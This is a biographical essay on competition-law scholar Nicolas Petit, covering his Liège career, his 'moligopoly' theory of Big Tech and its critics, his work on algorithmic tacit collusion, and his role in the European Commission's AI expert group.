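# Nicolas Petit: a career in competition law, from Liège to the European University Institute

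## Legal training and the Liège years

Nicolas Petit is a French-Belgian scholar of competition law, which Americans call antitrust. He holds a chair at the European University Institute (EUI), a postgraduate university in Florence, and heads its law department. Outside the field, he is known mainly for his work on Big Tech and AI law. In *Big Tech and the Digital Economy*, he argues that a technology firm can hold a monopoly in its original market and still behave like a firm under competitive pressure. He also sat on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 AI ethics guidelines. Before moving to Florence, he spent more than a decade at the University of Liège in Belgium, where he became known for his work on more traditional questions of competition law.

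### Some terms

Competition law forbids firms to rig markets and lets authorities block harmful mergers. Its clearest target is the cartel, an agreement between competitors, for example to fix prices or divide up customers. In *Sur le droit de la concurrence*, an interview from his Liège years, Petit named steel and glass as traditional cartel industries. He also gave a more surprising example, international removal companies, whose cartel the Commission had recently exposed. A family gains nothing by comparing quotes from three removal companies that have already agreed on the price.

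Abuse of dominance concerns a single powerful firm. The Belgian Competition Authority's *Code of Economic Law*, an English translation of the Belgian statute, defines dominance as the ability to act, to an appreciable extent, independently of competitors, customers and suppliers. A firm may lawfully hold that power but not abuse it. The economist Mats Bergman gives the example of an airport in his introduction to the Swedish Competition Authority's *The Pros and Cons of Price Discrimination* (2005). Airlines that want to serve the city have to land there, so an owner who charges domestic carriers less than foreign ones gives the domestic carriers a competitive advantage.

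The OECD's *Mise en œuvre du droit de la concurrence sur les marchés oligopolistiques* (2015) describes an oligopoly as a market with few competitors and obstacles to entry, so that each firm's best decision depends on what the others do. Suppose one of three petrol stations on the same road cuts its price by five cents. The other two see the new price on the sign and match it within the hour, so the first station wins few new customers and earns less from its old ones. All three owners can foresee this, so nobody cuts, and the price stays high although they haven't spoken to one another. In this situation, called tacit collusion, drivers pay about as much as they would under a cartel, but there is no agreement for the law to punish.

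The European University Institute's staff profile, *Nicolas Petit*, credits Petit with contributions to the "more economic approach" to deciding such cases, which it describes as an emphasis on economics and empirical evidence. Michael Wise writes in an OECD report, *Droit et politique de la concurrence dans l'Union européenne*, that the core idea for dominant firms is that liability should depend on harmful effects on competition.

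A loyalty rebate shows the difference. Suppose a dominant drinks company sells cola to a café at €10 a crate and gives 10% back on everything if the café buys all 100 of its crates from the company. A rule based on form prohibits the rebate because a dominant firm is paying for exclusivity. The economist Simon Bishop, writing in the Swedish volume, would look instead at the quantity open to competition. If customers insist on the famous brand for 80 crates, a rival can compete only for the other 20. The café pays €900 if it stays loyal and €800 for the 80 crates if it does not, which leaves €100 for the rival's 20 crates, or €5 each. An efficient rival can match the offer if a crate costs €4 to make, but not if it costs €6, in which case the rebate may well be shutting the rival out.

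### From Paris to a Liège doctorate

Petit's *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to 2025, lists a master's in public law from Paris V (2001), a master's in European business law from Paris II (2002) and an LL.M. (a one-year master of laws) from the College of Europe in Bruges (2003). According to his older, fuller CV, he came first in his year at Paris V and second in Bruges. By late 2005 he had assisted a judge in the commercial chamber of the Cour de cassation, the French supreme court for civil and commercial cases, and was working on a doctorate at Liège.

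His main collaborator there was Damien Geradin, who taught at both Liège and Bruges. They published on competition policy in the southern Mediterranean in 2003 and 2004, and on judicial remedies in 2005. They also started a blog, Antitrust Hotch Potch, which the Swedish Competition Authority described as the first academic blog on European competition law.

The longest-lived idea from this partnership is probably the one in Geradin and Petit's *Price Discrimination Under EC Competition Law* (2006). The treaty forbids a dominant firm to apply "dissimilar conditions to equivalent transactions" where this puts some of its trading partners at a competitive disadvantage. Read broadly, that could catch nearly any discount. Geradin and Petit thought that the Commission and the courts had gone wrong by treating quite different practices as one offence, and they sorted the cases by their effect on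 competition. Bergman summarises an earlier version of the argument:

- Some price differences exclude the dominant firm's own rivals, as loyalty rebates and selective price cuts can. The law should judge these under the rule on exclusion, and condemn them only if they do exclude.
- Others put some of the firm's customers at a disadvantage against other customers, as in the airport case. If the firm also competes with those customers, by running an airline of its own for instance, this is again a matter of exclusion.
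- Others follow national borders. A higher price in one member state should not in itself be an abuse. Authorities should go after the measures that stop traders from buying in the cheap country and selling in the dear one.

The discrimination clause itself would then rarely apply. It would cover a dominant firm that disadvantages some customers without competing against them, which is seldom in the firm's interest; most of the actual cases involve worse terms for foreigners. A drawback of the scheme is that a test of effects is harder to enforce than a flat ban, but it is a good example of two lawyers applying the economic approach.

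Petit was also a visiting researcher at Harvard Law School, but sources differ on the year. He gives 2006 in both CVs, while the EUI gives 2005, as does *PETIT Nicolas*, a profile from the LCII, his research institute at Liège. He was probably accepted in 2005 and went in 2006. *LL.M. in European Competition and IP law* (2010), a University of Liège brochure for applicants, says Harvard "selected" him in 2005, and the biographical note that the Swedish authority printed in November 2005 does not mention a Harvard stay.

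In May 2007 he completed his doctorate on how European law deals with oligopolies and tacit collusion. The Brussels publisher Bruylant published it as *Oligopoles, collusion tacite et droit communautaire de la concurrence* (2007). In 2008 it won the Jacques Lassier Prize, which the International League of Competition Law has given every few years since 1982 in memory of a former chairman. The League's *Jacques Lassier Prize* lists Petit as the only laureate for that year. The Institute of Competition Law in Paris gave the thesis second place in its competition.

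### Howrey and the Liège chair

From 2007 to 2009 Petit was an associate in the antitrust department at the Brussels office of Howrey LLP, an American law firm. According to the University of Liège, he advised on restrictive agreements, abuse of dominance and mergers, particularly in high-tech and telecommunications cases.

He was teaching at the same time, which accounts for a second disagreement over dates. Petit lists himself as full professor at Liège from 2009. The College of Europe's *Nicolas PETIT* gives 2007, and the International Center for Law & Economics' *Nicolas Petit* lists him as professor there from 2007 to 2020. Documents from the time support Petit's date. The title page of his 2007 book gives his rank as "chargé de cours", which is below full professor, and he signed a 2008 interview with the head of the Belgian competition authority, *Jacques Steenbergen*, in the same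 way. But the University of Liège's *Nicolas Petit* (2008), a staff record for 2007-2008, already lists him as holder of the classes on European competition law, its procedure and its economics. He therefore taught from 2007 and became full professor in 2009.

The post came with the LL.M. in competition and intellectual property law, which Geradin had created in 2004 and Petit was directing by 2010. The programme took 25 to 30 students a year and was taught in French and English, and most of the teachers had worked in law firms, companies or public bodies. Petit's own economics course started with prices, costs and market failure, then covered how firms acquire market power by merging, strengthen it by driving out rivals, and exploit it through cartels or excessive prices.

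In *ULg* (2011), a post on Chillin'Competition, the second blog he founded, Petit announced a version of the degree entirely in English. He wrote that the fees of several hundred euros left his research centre with little money, but also meant that Liège had no financial reason to pass weak students.

### The Liège Competition and Innovation Institute

In 2013 the University of Liège created a research centre, the LCII, to study how competition and innovation affect each other, a question that would occupy much of Petit's later career. Competition can push a firm to invent, but it can also reduce the profits that would have paid for the research. The LCII set out to use both law and economics, and aimed to influence policy across Europe as well as scholarship.

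In practice that meant bringing together lawyers from the law faculty and economists from HEC Liège, the university's management school. The institute wanted to use data, experiments and formal models to test the intuitions that legislators and judges usually rely on. Its leadership also paired a lawyer with an economist. Petit's older CV lists him as director, while Bruegel's *Nicolas Petit*, a speaker profile from the Brussels think tank, lists him as co-director. The second title seems more accurate, because the LCII's *GAUTIER Axel* names the economist Axel Gautier as co-founder and co-director.

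The two wrote together on "commitments", a procedure in which a firm under investigation offers to change its conduct and the authority closes the case in return. LCII describes their paper as a formal model for choosing the best procedure under uncertainty about the law (whether this sort of conduct is illegal) and about the facts (whether the firm did it). The distinction is useful because a deal can avoid a long dispute over evidence, but it leaves an unclear rule unclear for the next firm too.

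Petit wrote the institute's first policy brief, a short paper for non-specialists, on whether UEFA's limits on spending by football clubs comply with competition law. In another, he considered whether Uber was an unfair competitor or a champion of the sharing economy. Colleagues covered net neutrality, cloud computing and the value of the data that Facebook and Twitter hold. He and Dirk Auer published an article on two-sided markets, in which a business such as a payment-card network serves two groups of customers who need each other. The institute's doctoral students included Jorge Marcos Ramos, who was tracing the origins of the concept of dominance in EU law. The institute also ran quick seminars for practitioners, and scheduled one on *Intel*, a major case on rebates, for four days after the judgment was due in June 2014.

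Patents were another regular subject of the institute's work, and one of its funders had a commercial interest in them. The LCII's *Funding* lists two sources, a University of Liège research grant and a grant from Qualcomm, an American chip company that also licenses patents on mobile-phone technology. The Qualcomm money went mainly to doctoral and postdoctoral researchers and to events. The university paid the professors, every donor signed a non-influence agreement, and each paper was to disclose who had financed it. These are sensible safeguards against a sponsor dictating results, but they do less to prevent a sponsor from influencing the choice of topics.

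### Posts outside Liège

From 2008 to 2016, Petit was also a visiting professor at EDHEC, a business school in Lille, where he taught a course on EU competition law and business strategy. He was then a research professor at the University of South Australia in Adelaide until 2019.

He also helped to run two institutions that bring together academics and practising lawyers. One was the Global Competition Law Centre, a think tank at the College of Europe that sponsors have funded since it began in 2004. Petit directed it from 2010 to 2014, after Geradin, and managed its seminars and publications. The other was the Brussels School of Competition, which he founded in 2010 with Charles Gheur and Philippe Lambrecht, according to Wikipedia's *Brussels Study Center* (the school changed its name in 2024). Lambrecht was secretary-general of the Federation of Enterprises in Belgium, the employers' organisation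 that housed the school. The University of Liège calls the school the LCII's "twin institution", and part of the English-language LL.M. took place there.

His one public office was as an assessor at the Belgian competition authority, which a law of April 2013 had set up in a new form. That September the cabinet approved a list of assessors for six-year terms, with Petit and Gheur among the French speakers, according to the government's notice *Nomination des assesseurs de l'Autorité belge de la concurrence* (news.belgium.be, 2013). Petit dates his term from 2014 to 2020, so it presumably started some months after the cabinet's decision.

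An assessor is close to a part-time judge, which is what the Brussels School of Competition (BSC) calls Petit. The role gave him a share in deciding cases under the rules he taught. A prosecutor inside the authority investigates a case, and a separate body, the Competition College, decides it. E.CA Economics (2022), a consultancy, explains that for each case the College consists of the authority's president and two assessors. It rules on infringements that the prosecutors have not settled or closed, and on mergers that need more than a simplified review.

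Petit received his best-known prize of the Liège period on 28 March 2017, when the trade journal Global Competition Review gave him its Academic Excellence Award for an outstanding contribution to competition policy in the previous year. The LCII's *Nicolas Petit is double prize winner* (2017) reports that he wrote or co-wrote seven papers in 2016, on subjects including intellectual property and Chinese state capitalism. Two of them were among the ten most downloaded antitrust papers of the year on SSRN, an online library of working papers. Downloads measure attention more than quality, but the award had previously gone to leading scholars in the field, including Richard Whish and Herbert Hovenkamp. Petit took up his chair in Florence three years after receiving the award.

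## The main books and the theory of moligopoly

Petit's first three books deal with competition law as courts and authorities apply it. *Big Tech and the Digital Economy*, his best known, is more speculative. In it he concludes that the field's usual tools often describe technology firms incorrectly.

### The earlier books

Petit's 2007 book, his published thesis, is about the gap in the law on tacit collusion. The three petrol stations have made no agreement, and none of them need be dominant, so neither the ban on cartels nor the ban on abuse of dominance applies. An authority can block a merger that would make this sort of market more likely, but that doesn't help where the oligopoly already exists. Petit kept working on the problem for years. His older CV lists a 2010 paper with David Henry, "Why the EUMR should not enjoy a Monopoly over Tacit Collusion" (the EUMR is the EU's merger regulation),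 and a 2016 article on possible legislation against "shared monopolization".

*EU Competition Law and Economics* (2012), which he wrote with Damien Geradin and the economist Anne Layne-Farrar, is a textbook on the rules and the economics behind them. *Droit européen de la concurrence* (2013) is his own survey of the field in French, with a second edition in 2018. It won the French prize for law book of the year, which he received at the country's constitutional court, according to his speaker's biography at Global Competition Review.

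### From a working paper to a book

By 2015 Petit was giving talks about "moligopolists", and in October 2016 he set out the idea in a working paper, *Technology Giants, the "Moligopoly" Hypothesis and Holistic Competition*. He had noticed that technology journalists wrote about a "Great Tech War" between Apple, Facebook, Google and Amazon, while antitrust lawyers and economists described each company as an entrenched monopolist. Petit suggested that both groups were right, and combined "monopoly" and "oligopoly" into "moligopoly". A moligopolist holds a monopoly in its original market, as Google does in search, but behaves across many other markets like one of several nervous competitors. He notes that he had no funding for the study.

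In 2018 he won a Belgian research scholarship for a one-year sabbatical and became a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. Petit dates the fellowship from 2018 to 2020 in his latest CV, while the European University Institute gives only 2018. He was working on the book's material at the time. In December 2018 he summarized the theory in a Dutch economics journal, in *American tech giants are fiercely competitive monopolies* (2018). He signed the article as a research fellow at Stanford, with a note that it drew on a forthcoming book.

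Petit first expected *Big Tech and the Digital Economy*, then called *Tech Giants, Competition and Innovation*, to appear in 2018, and later in 2019. In *Competition rules for Big Tech and the digital economy* (2020), the Brussels think tank CERRE announced a launch debate for June 2020 and gave July as the publication date. Oxford University Press published the book on 8 October 2020. The delays probably explain why some biographies, including ProMarket's, still date it to 2019. A related article, "Are 'FANGs' Monopolies?", won an Antitrust Writing Award in 2020, according to the bookseller Abbey's.

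Petit also had the idea of inviting scholars to comment publicly on the book. Chillin'Competition, the blog he had founded, published their essays that October and November, and several of the best objections to the theory come from them.

### What the firms tell investors

Petit begins by rejecting both sides of the policy debate. Steven Cernak, an American antitrust lawyer, gives the fullest account of this part in *How to Evaluate Alleged Monopolies* (2021). The neostructuralists, on one side, see concentrated economic power as a political danger. Petit thinks they assume that big is bad and take too little interest in how the firms behave. The other side judges firms by their effect on consumer welfare, but its members disagree among themselves. Some defend the technology firms because their prices are low or zero. Petit considers this hasty, since low prices do not prove that consumers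 are unharmed. Others want tougher enforcement because prices could be lower still, or research budgets larger. Petit replies that they are comparing real markets with a perfect one that nobody has shown to be possible.

For his own evidence, Petit used sources that are unusual in antitrust analysis. He read the 10-Ks of Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Netflix, Google and Microsoft, the annual reports in which American listed companies describe their competition and main business risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission. He then compared them with research by financial analysts. Both sources describe the competition as fierce or intense, though little of it comes from close substitutes. The firms worry about each other, about older companies such as IBM and Oracle, about foreign ones such as Spotify and Tencent, and about rivals they cannot yet identify. Some of them also spend a larger share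 of their revenue on research than is normal in defence or pharmaceuticals, which would be unusual for a monopolist that faced little competitive pressure.

Companies have a reason to exaggerate competition in these filings. Cernak, who helped to write such disclosures as an in-house lawyer, says they are always over-inclusive, because a firm that has warned investors of a danger is harder to sue if it materialises. Petit answers that senior executives must vouch for the reports under severe penalties, and that studies have also found incentives to understate competition. This reassured Cernak. But the legal scholar Giorgio Monti, in *Recalibrating Competition Law*, suggests a check that Petit did not make. The manufacturer 3M once admitted in court to holding a monopoly, so one could see whether its filings differ from the others. If 3M also wrote about fierce competition, the 10-Ks would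 be poor evidence of it.

Monti also has a simpler explanation for what Petit found. A technology firm sells in many markets and may have no serious competitor in one but plenty in the others. It would then truthfully report a lot of competition while feeling no competitive pressure where it is dominant. Company-wide filings cannot easily rule this out. To infer moligopoly from the 10-Ks, Petit needs to explain why a firm would consider the monopoly itself insecure.

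### Tipping and indirect entry

The reason he gives is uncertainty. Many digital products have network effects, meaning that each new user makes the product more valuable to the others. Past a certain number of users, each gain in users attracts more and one firm moves far ahead of the rest, which economists call tipping. Before that point, a single mistake can ruin a company. Afterwards, the winner must still fear that new technology or a change in taste will tip the market towards another firm, as happened to Myspace, or make the whole market unimportant.

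According to the abstract of *A Concrete Theory of Moligopoly*, the book's central chapter, many of the six firms share properties including diversification, long-termism and exploration. Exploration here means funding research without deciding in advance what it should produce. Amazon developed its cloud business almost by accident, and Google and Microsoft followed.

Pierre Larouche, in *The Moligopoly Scenario as a research agenda*, traces this to the economist William Baumol, who argued that fear of a competitor's sudden entry can discipline even a monopolist. Baumol's theory has had little influence on actual cases. Petit tries to make it more useful by specifying where entry will come from. Direct entry means offering a perfect substitute for an existing product, while indirect entry means offering an imperfect substitute or a complement, which people use together with the existing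 product. Petit expects technology firms to avoid direct entry into tipped markets and to compete by indirect entry into markets that are still open.

His example is Microsoft in the 1990s. Suppose 90 of every 100 computer users have Windows and 5 have a rival operating system. A software company that can afford to write only one version of its program will write it for the 90. The rival system therefore has fewer programs, so it attracts few new users, and the next software company makes the same choice. Even a better operating system would probably lose. The firms that did weaken Microsoft built search engines, social networks and other internet applications. These ran on Windows, and at first they made a Windows computer more useful. But as people spent more of their time online, it mattered less which operating system they had. In 2004 the European Commission still put Microsoft's share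 of the market for PC operating systems above 90%, but that figure did not measure the more important competition from internet applications.

Petit returned to this history in November 2020 in ProMarket, an online magazine from the University of Chicago. He drew on work by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein, who found that the centre of the computer industry moved about once a decade, from mainframes to minicomputers, then to microcomputers and servers. Each shift came through indirect entry, and new firms won. Petit sees the same pattern in TikTok, which entered social networking without a network of friends, and in Zoom. By contrast, even Microsoft nearly always failed when it attacked another platform directly.

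Frédéric Marty, in *Protecting the competitive process, not a competitive structure*, finds much of this persuasive but doubts that everyone faces the same uncertainty. A platform with data on hundreds of millions of users can spot a rising competitor earlier than the dominant firms of the last century could. He adds that a firm may face strong competition from other "ecosystems" (a platform together with the businesses and users around it) and still have great power inside its own. For example, competitive pressure from Google on Apple does little to help an app developer who depends on the iPhone.

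### What authorities should do

The policy in the book differs sharply from Petit's first proposal. In 2016, and again in the 2018 article, he suggested that authorities screen for genuine moligopolists, firms always looking for customers whom nobody yet served, and leave their core markets alone. By 2020 he wanted authorities to be stricter in those core markets, because they have tipped and other firms no longer have an incentive to enter, and more lenient in markets that are still open.

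He does not want authorities to create new rivals in a tipped market. Users gain from being on the same network, so dividing it would cost them something, and network effects might well produce a single winner again. He is therefore sceptical of break-ups, compulsory data sharing and interoperability, which means making a service work with its competitors, so that for instance messages can pass between apps. Antitrust should instead apply "a pressure equivalent to" rivalry, a phrase that Pınar Akman discusses in *How do you solve a problem like Maria (or, say, Big Tech)?* If a monopolist cannot count on its profits, it has to look for new products. Petit considers several ways of doing this:

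- Authorities could presume that a merger between direct competitors in a tipped market is harmful, and be tougher on "killer acquisitions", in which a large firm buys a young company before it can become a threat.
- They could let the businesses on one side of a platform bargain with it together, so that it takes a smaller share of the proceeds.
- They could restrict clauses that oblige sellers to give a platform their best terms.

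Akman thinks the theory is sound but very difficult to put into practice. Forming bargaining groups, for example, might mean building one monopoly to fight another. Monti doubts that this is strict enforcement. The French competition authority made Google negotiate with each news publisher over payment for extracts, and Monti asks whether Petit would have the authority encourage the publishers to collude instead. Petit also considers direct control of excessive prices, the most obvious way to reduce monopoly profits, but rejects it. Cernak admires the book but calls its section on antitrust implications rushed. Petit spends 190 pages on the theory and about 15 applying it to past cases.

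He gave a clearer example of the strict side in his ProMarket article. Apple took 30% of payments inside apps when it opened its App Store, and it took the same share more than a decade later, although Google had entered the market with Android. Apple had just announced a lower 15% rate for small developers. Petit thought the unchanged rate suggested market power that competition would not soon remove. He thought Apple might be breaking the law by stopping developers from bypassing its payment system, if the restriction was no longer justified once the market had tipped.

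The theory can make merger control stricter too. In 2014 the Commission allowed Facebook to buy WhatsApp after examining a market limited to consumer messaging apps on smartphones. Evidence later emerged that Facebook had felt threatened by WhatsApp. Renato Nazzini, in *Beyond a bananas approach to antitrust*, thinks that if mergers like this one did harm, authorities cleared them because they failed to see the harm, and that the law already let them act. He also shares Petit's view that competition law can protect rivalry but cannot create it. Nancy Rose and Jonathan Sallet are less sure. At a seminar at the Harvard Kennedy School, they asked whether authorities have put too little effort into promoting direct competition because they believe that tipped markets are unbeatable, which would make the belief partly self-fulfilling.

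### Leveraging and Google Shopping

Leveraging means using power in one market to gain a position in another. Petit would mostly allow it in markets that have not tipped, because the large technology firms are often best able to challenge each other there. He makes an exception for defensive leveraging, in which a firm enters a new market to stop it from threatening the firm's existing monopoly. He gives the American case against Microsoft as the model.

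Google Shopping shows how far this goes. In 2017 the Commission found that Google had abused its dominance in search by promoting its own price-comparison service in the results and demoting competing comparison sites, which then lost market share. Petit objects that the Commission defined the market too narrowly. People also look for products on Amazon and eBay, and the comparison sites may have lost ground to them. Seen this way, Google was a challenger in an open market, and Petit argues that incumbents deserve an equal chance to enter such markets. Monti works through the test that Petit would apply:

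1. Is Google using its power in search to enter comparison shopping? Yes.
2. Is it shutting competitors out of comparison shopping? Yes, if that is the right market to look at.
3. Do comparison sites threaten Google's monopoly in search? No.
4. Did Google enter only as a cheap way to exclude others? No, because its service is still running.

Google would therefore have won. In fact it lost, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Monti thinks this burden of proof is almost impossible to meet, and would rather let the dominant firm defend itself by showing that its conduct was efficient. The third question looks like the weakest part of the test. Hardly anyone in the mid-1990s could have proved that a search engine threatened Windows, but Petit's own theory depends on threats of that kind.

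Larouche objects to the leniency for a different reason. Petit believes that competition among the large firms already produces enough invention, so newcomers need no special protection. But an established firm has existing sales to lose. Microsoft had to fit Teams, its video-calling product, into the software it already sold, while Zoom was free to design whatever worked best. Larouche concludes that the law should keep markets open to newcomers and protect rivalry even in untipped markets. Research by Bresnahan and Greenstein seems to support him. Petit uses it to show that incumbents rarely win the next market, so their expansion is less alarming than it looks. But if newcomers usually bring the change, there is also good reason to worry when an incumbent shuts them out.

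Petit would leave privacy violations, fake news and hate speech to regulation. More competition would not necessarily reduce them, since two social networks competing for the same advertisers might both collect more data. In a passage quoted at Truth on the Market, the blog of the International Center for Law & Economics, he sees "a plausible chance" that more competition would start a race to the bottom. Monti largely agrees with him on this point.

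### Replies and court rulings

Petit did not answer his critics in the Chillin'Competition symposium, whose last instalment consists of four more essays. Truth on the Market held a second symposium in 2021. Petit wrote its closing post, but he used it to discuss five antitrust bills then before the US Congress.

He did take up Marty's problem of how to tell whether a market has tipped. In ProMarket (2021) he proposed looking at how hard the leading firm works to win new users. AOL, the internet provider, raised its prices in 1998 and kept gaining subscribers, which suggests the market had tipped. Spotify was paying celebrities millions for exclusive podcasts, so podcasting had probably not tipped. The investigator needs data from only one company, but the accounts must be broken down by product, and firms rarely publish accounts in that form.

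The test gives a doubtful result for Google, whose largest effort of this kind is paying to be the default search engine on other companies' devices. Petit counts these payments as spending to expand demand, which would suggest that search has not tipped. Judge Amit Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, treats them as the offence. He had ruled in 2024 that Google paid billions to browser developers, device makers and mobile carriers for default positions, and that the agreements illegally maintained its monopoly. A firm that feels threatened may spend money on inventing something or on locking out competitors.

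Petit had already criticised the government's case in November 2020. He argued that Google would rather pay nothing and had developed Android partly to reduce what it owed Apple and other manufacturers, so the payments might reflect Apple's power over access to iPhone users. In October 2025 he announced on Bluesky a paper arguing that the case had found monopoly power "on the wrong side of the bargaining table". This is a reasonable point about who gets the money, but it does not settle whether the payments exclude anyone. A dominant drinks company would also prefer not to pay cafés a loyalty rebate, yet the rebate could still exclude its rivals.

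The ruling on Meta, Facebook's parent company, fits the theory better. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American antitrust authorities, wanted to undo the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In the 2021 article, Petit called it "remarkable" that the FTC did not count TikTok as a competitor, and wrote that the agency might have had a stronger case if it had asked whether other groups of users had tipped to Facebook. In April 2025 he described the Meta and Google cases as examples of "time inconsistency", in which a correction that looks efficient today causes distortions later. Firms may, for example, invest less in the companies they buy if they expect an authority to reopen the deal ten years later.

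The FTC lost its case against Meta in November 2025. According to Dechert's *FTC v. Meta Platforms* (2025), a law firm's summary, the court found no proof that Meta currently held a monopoly, and named TikTok as its "fiercest rival". This is close to what Petit would have predicted, because TikTok grew by offering something different from Facebook. But the court judged the market as it stood in 2025. Whether Facebook harmed competition when it bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 is a separate question, on which Petit's merger proposals are fairly strict.

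## How he came to work on AI law

Petit taught AI law before he published on it. He lists a course on the law of AI from 2015 to 2020 in his latest CV and gives its Liège title, "Law of Robots and Artificial Intelligences", in an older one. His publications on the subject began in 2017, with a long paper on regulation, an editorial on antitrust and AI, and a book chapter on pricing software.

Petit's long paper, *Law and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robots*, came out in March 2017. In it, he asked whether lawmakers should write special rules for these technologies or leave disputes to the ordinary law of property, contract and liability. He thought many regulators were acting without a clear method. He proposed that the answer should depend on the externality, meaning the cost or benefit that an AI system creates for third parties. He classed externalities as discrete, systemic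 or existential, and developed this classification with a co-author three years later.

He also began reworking the paper under a title that played on "the law of the horse". Judge Frank Easterbrook had used that phrase to mock the habit of inventing a new field of law for each new technology. The general rules on accidents and sales already cover accidents caused by horses and sales of horses.

### Can pricing software collude?

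The editorial and the chapter brought Petit back to tacit collusion, the subject of his doctorate. In the editorial, *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence*, Petit (2017) wrote that the hype around AI had reached antitrust the year before. The most prominent book was *Virtual Competition*, in which Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke predicted the "end of competition as we know it" and called for more government intervention. Petit compared this literature with science fiction, though he allowed that science fiction can raise fascinating research questions.

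The question for antitrust was whether software would let larger groups of firms collude without an agreement. Three petrol stations can do this fairly easily, but it gets harder as the number of firms grows. The economist Reinhard Selten once wrote that "4 are few and 6 are many". Ezrachi and Stucke expected pricing algorithms to spread tacit collusion to markets with five or six large firms. If they were right, the gap in the law that Petit had described in his thesis would matter much more.

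*Algorithmic Pricing Agents and Tacit Collusion*, which Petit wrote with Ashwin Ittoo, examines whether the software of the time could collude tacitly without human help. Ittoo taught information systems at HEC Liège, so the chapter is more technical than most legal writing on the subject. He and Petit found little evidence of such collusion in real markets. The usual examples were petrol markets in Germany, Chile and Australia, where governments had made stations post their prices online. Those markets were already prone to tacit collusion, and people still made the pricing decisions. Ittoo and Petit also noted that prices had fallen for decades in air travel and electricity, which use algorithms heavily. This is weaker evidence, because prices can fall along with costs and still be higher than under competition.

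They then examined Q-learning, a common method by which a program learns from trial and error. Imagine that one of the petrol stations uses it. The program keeps a table with an entry, Q(s, a), for every situation s and every price a that it could charge. The entry estimates the profit that will follow from charging that price, now and later. After each round the program corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + β × max Q(s′, b)]

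Here r is the profit just earned, and max Q(s′, b) is the best entry in the next situation. The learning rate α sets how much new experience changes the old estimate, and β discounts future profit. Suppose the entry for €1.80 a litre is 1,000. The station charges that price and earns 150, and the best entry in the next situation is also 1,000. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.9, the new entry is 900 + 0.1 × (150 + 900), or 1,005. Most of the time the program picks the price with the highest entry, but it sometimes tests another.

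This works for a single program in a stable environment. If the station across the road is learning too, the best price keeps changing, and there is no longer a mathematical guarantee that the program will find it. Ittoo and Petit therefore turned to versions designed for several players. One of them, MinMax Q-learning, treats every gain for a rival as a loss for oneself, which makes little sense for firms that would all profit from higher prices. Nash Q-learning instead looks for a set of prices from which no firm would gain by moving alone. High, collusive prices can be such a set, so Ittoo and Petit accepted that these programs might collude in principle. They saw five obstacles in practice:

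- The program needs to know what each combination of prices is worth to its rivals, which the rivals keep to themselves.
- It can collect prices from public websites but not costs, and firms that sell to other businesses often publish no prices at all.
- The rivals change their behaviour as they learn, and there may be many stable sets of prices, so the programs need not settle on the same one.
- The tables grow very quickly. With n firms, m situations and A possible prices, they need n × m × Aⁿ entries.
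- Every program has to experiment with its prices, which makes it harder for the others to learn from them.

The size of the tables matters most for Ezrachi and Stucke's prediction. With 100 situations and ten possible prices, two firms need 20,000 entries, but six firms need 600 million. The method is therefore least practical in markets with more firms, where Ezrachi and Stucke expected collusion to spread.

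Ittoo and Petit concluded that algorithmic tacit collusion "should not presently be taken as a given". They left open whether deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network in place of the table, would remove some of the obstacles.

Ittoo and Petit were probably too sceptical about algorithmic collusion. They admitted that a firm may only need to know how its rivals will react, and the three station owners manage to collude without seeing each other's accounts. A program can also collude without a guarantee that it will. Q-learning programs had already colluded in an early experiment with a simulated oligopoly, but Ittoo and Petit gave the experiment little weight because later studies found that small changes in costs or prices could undo the result. Nazzini and Henderson (2024), in *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"*, wrote that self-learning algorithms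 reached collusive outcomes in many simulations. They also found "woefully little" research on real markets, so part of the chapter's criticism still held. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, treats the problem as a gap in Article 101, the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. Petit had written about the same gap in 2007, using the example of the station owners.

### The Commission's expert group

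In 2018 Petit joined the board of Wallonia's digital agency for a year, and in November he was a panellist at a US Federal Trade Commission hearing on algorithms, AI and predictive analytics. His most important appointment that year was to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG).

Petit joined the European Commission's expert group on AI in 2018, the date given in his CV. Stanford Law School's *Computational Antitrust* dates his membership from 2017, but the group did not exist then. The Commission opened applications on 9 March 2018 and, according to a notice from the European Commission (2018), closed them on 9 April. Nearly 500 people applied, and the Commission announced the 52 members on 14 June in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). Petit sent apologies for the first meeting two weeks later,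 according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

The group produced four documents before its mandate ended in July 2020. The best known is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019, which lists seven requirements that AI systems should meet. The group also made 33 recommendations on policy and investment, turned the guidelines into a checklist for developers, and considered how its recommendations would apply in healthcare, manufacturing and the public sector. The European Commission says the seven requirements guided its later legislative work on AI.

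### Four models of AI law

Three months after the mandate ended, Petit published his fullest account of how the law should deal with AI. He wrote *Models of Law and Regulation for AI* (Petit and De Cooman, 2020) with Jérôme De Cooman, a doctoral researcher at Liège. They describe four approaches that lawyers already take and find a serious fault in each. They republished the text as a chapter in a Routledge handbook (Petit and De Cooman, 2021).

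A lawyer who follows the "black letter" model asks how existing law applies to AI. For example, copyright protects original works, so can anyone own a song that a machine composed? Petit and De Cooman object that this often produces irrelevant answers. Lawyers need cases to reason about, and where none exist they borrow them from science fiction. Most science fiction before 2000 depicted people of our time in flying cars with human drivers. If lawyers had prepared for that, we would now have detailed law on flying cars and none on driverless ones. Existing law also has many rules on how people may treat machines, but almost none on how machines may treat people.

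The "emergent" model involves starting from a technology and working out what new rules it needs, as in books on the law of drones or the law of robots. The danger is that the new rules may be redundant. If a robot gardener causes damage while mowing the lawn, ordinary liability rules can deal with it, and a robot gardener act would add nothing. Petit and De Cooman think this is true of much AI law, because AI imitates what people do, which the law already covers.

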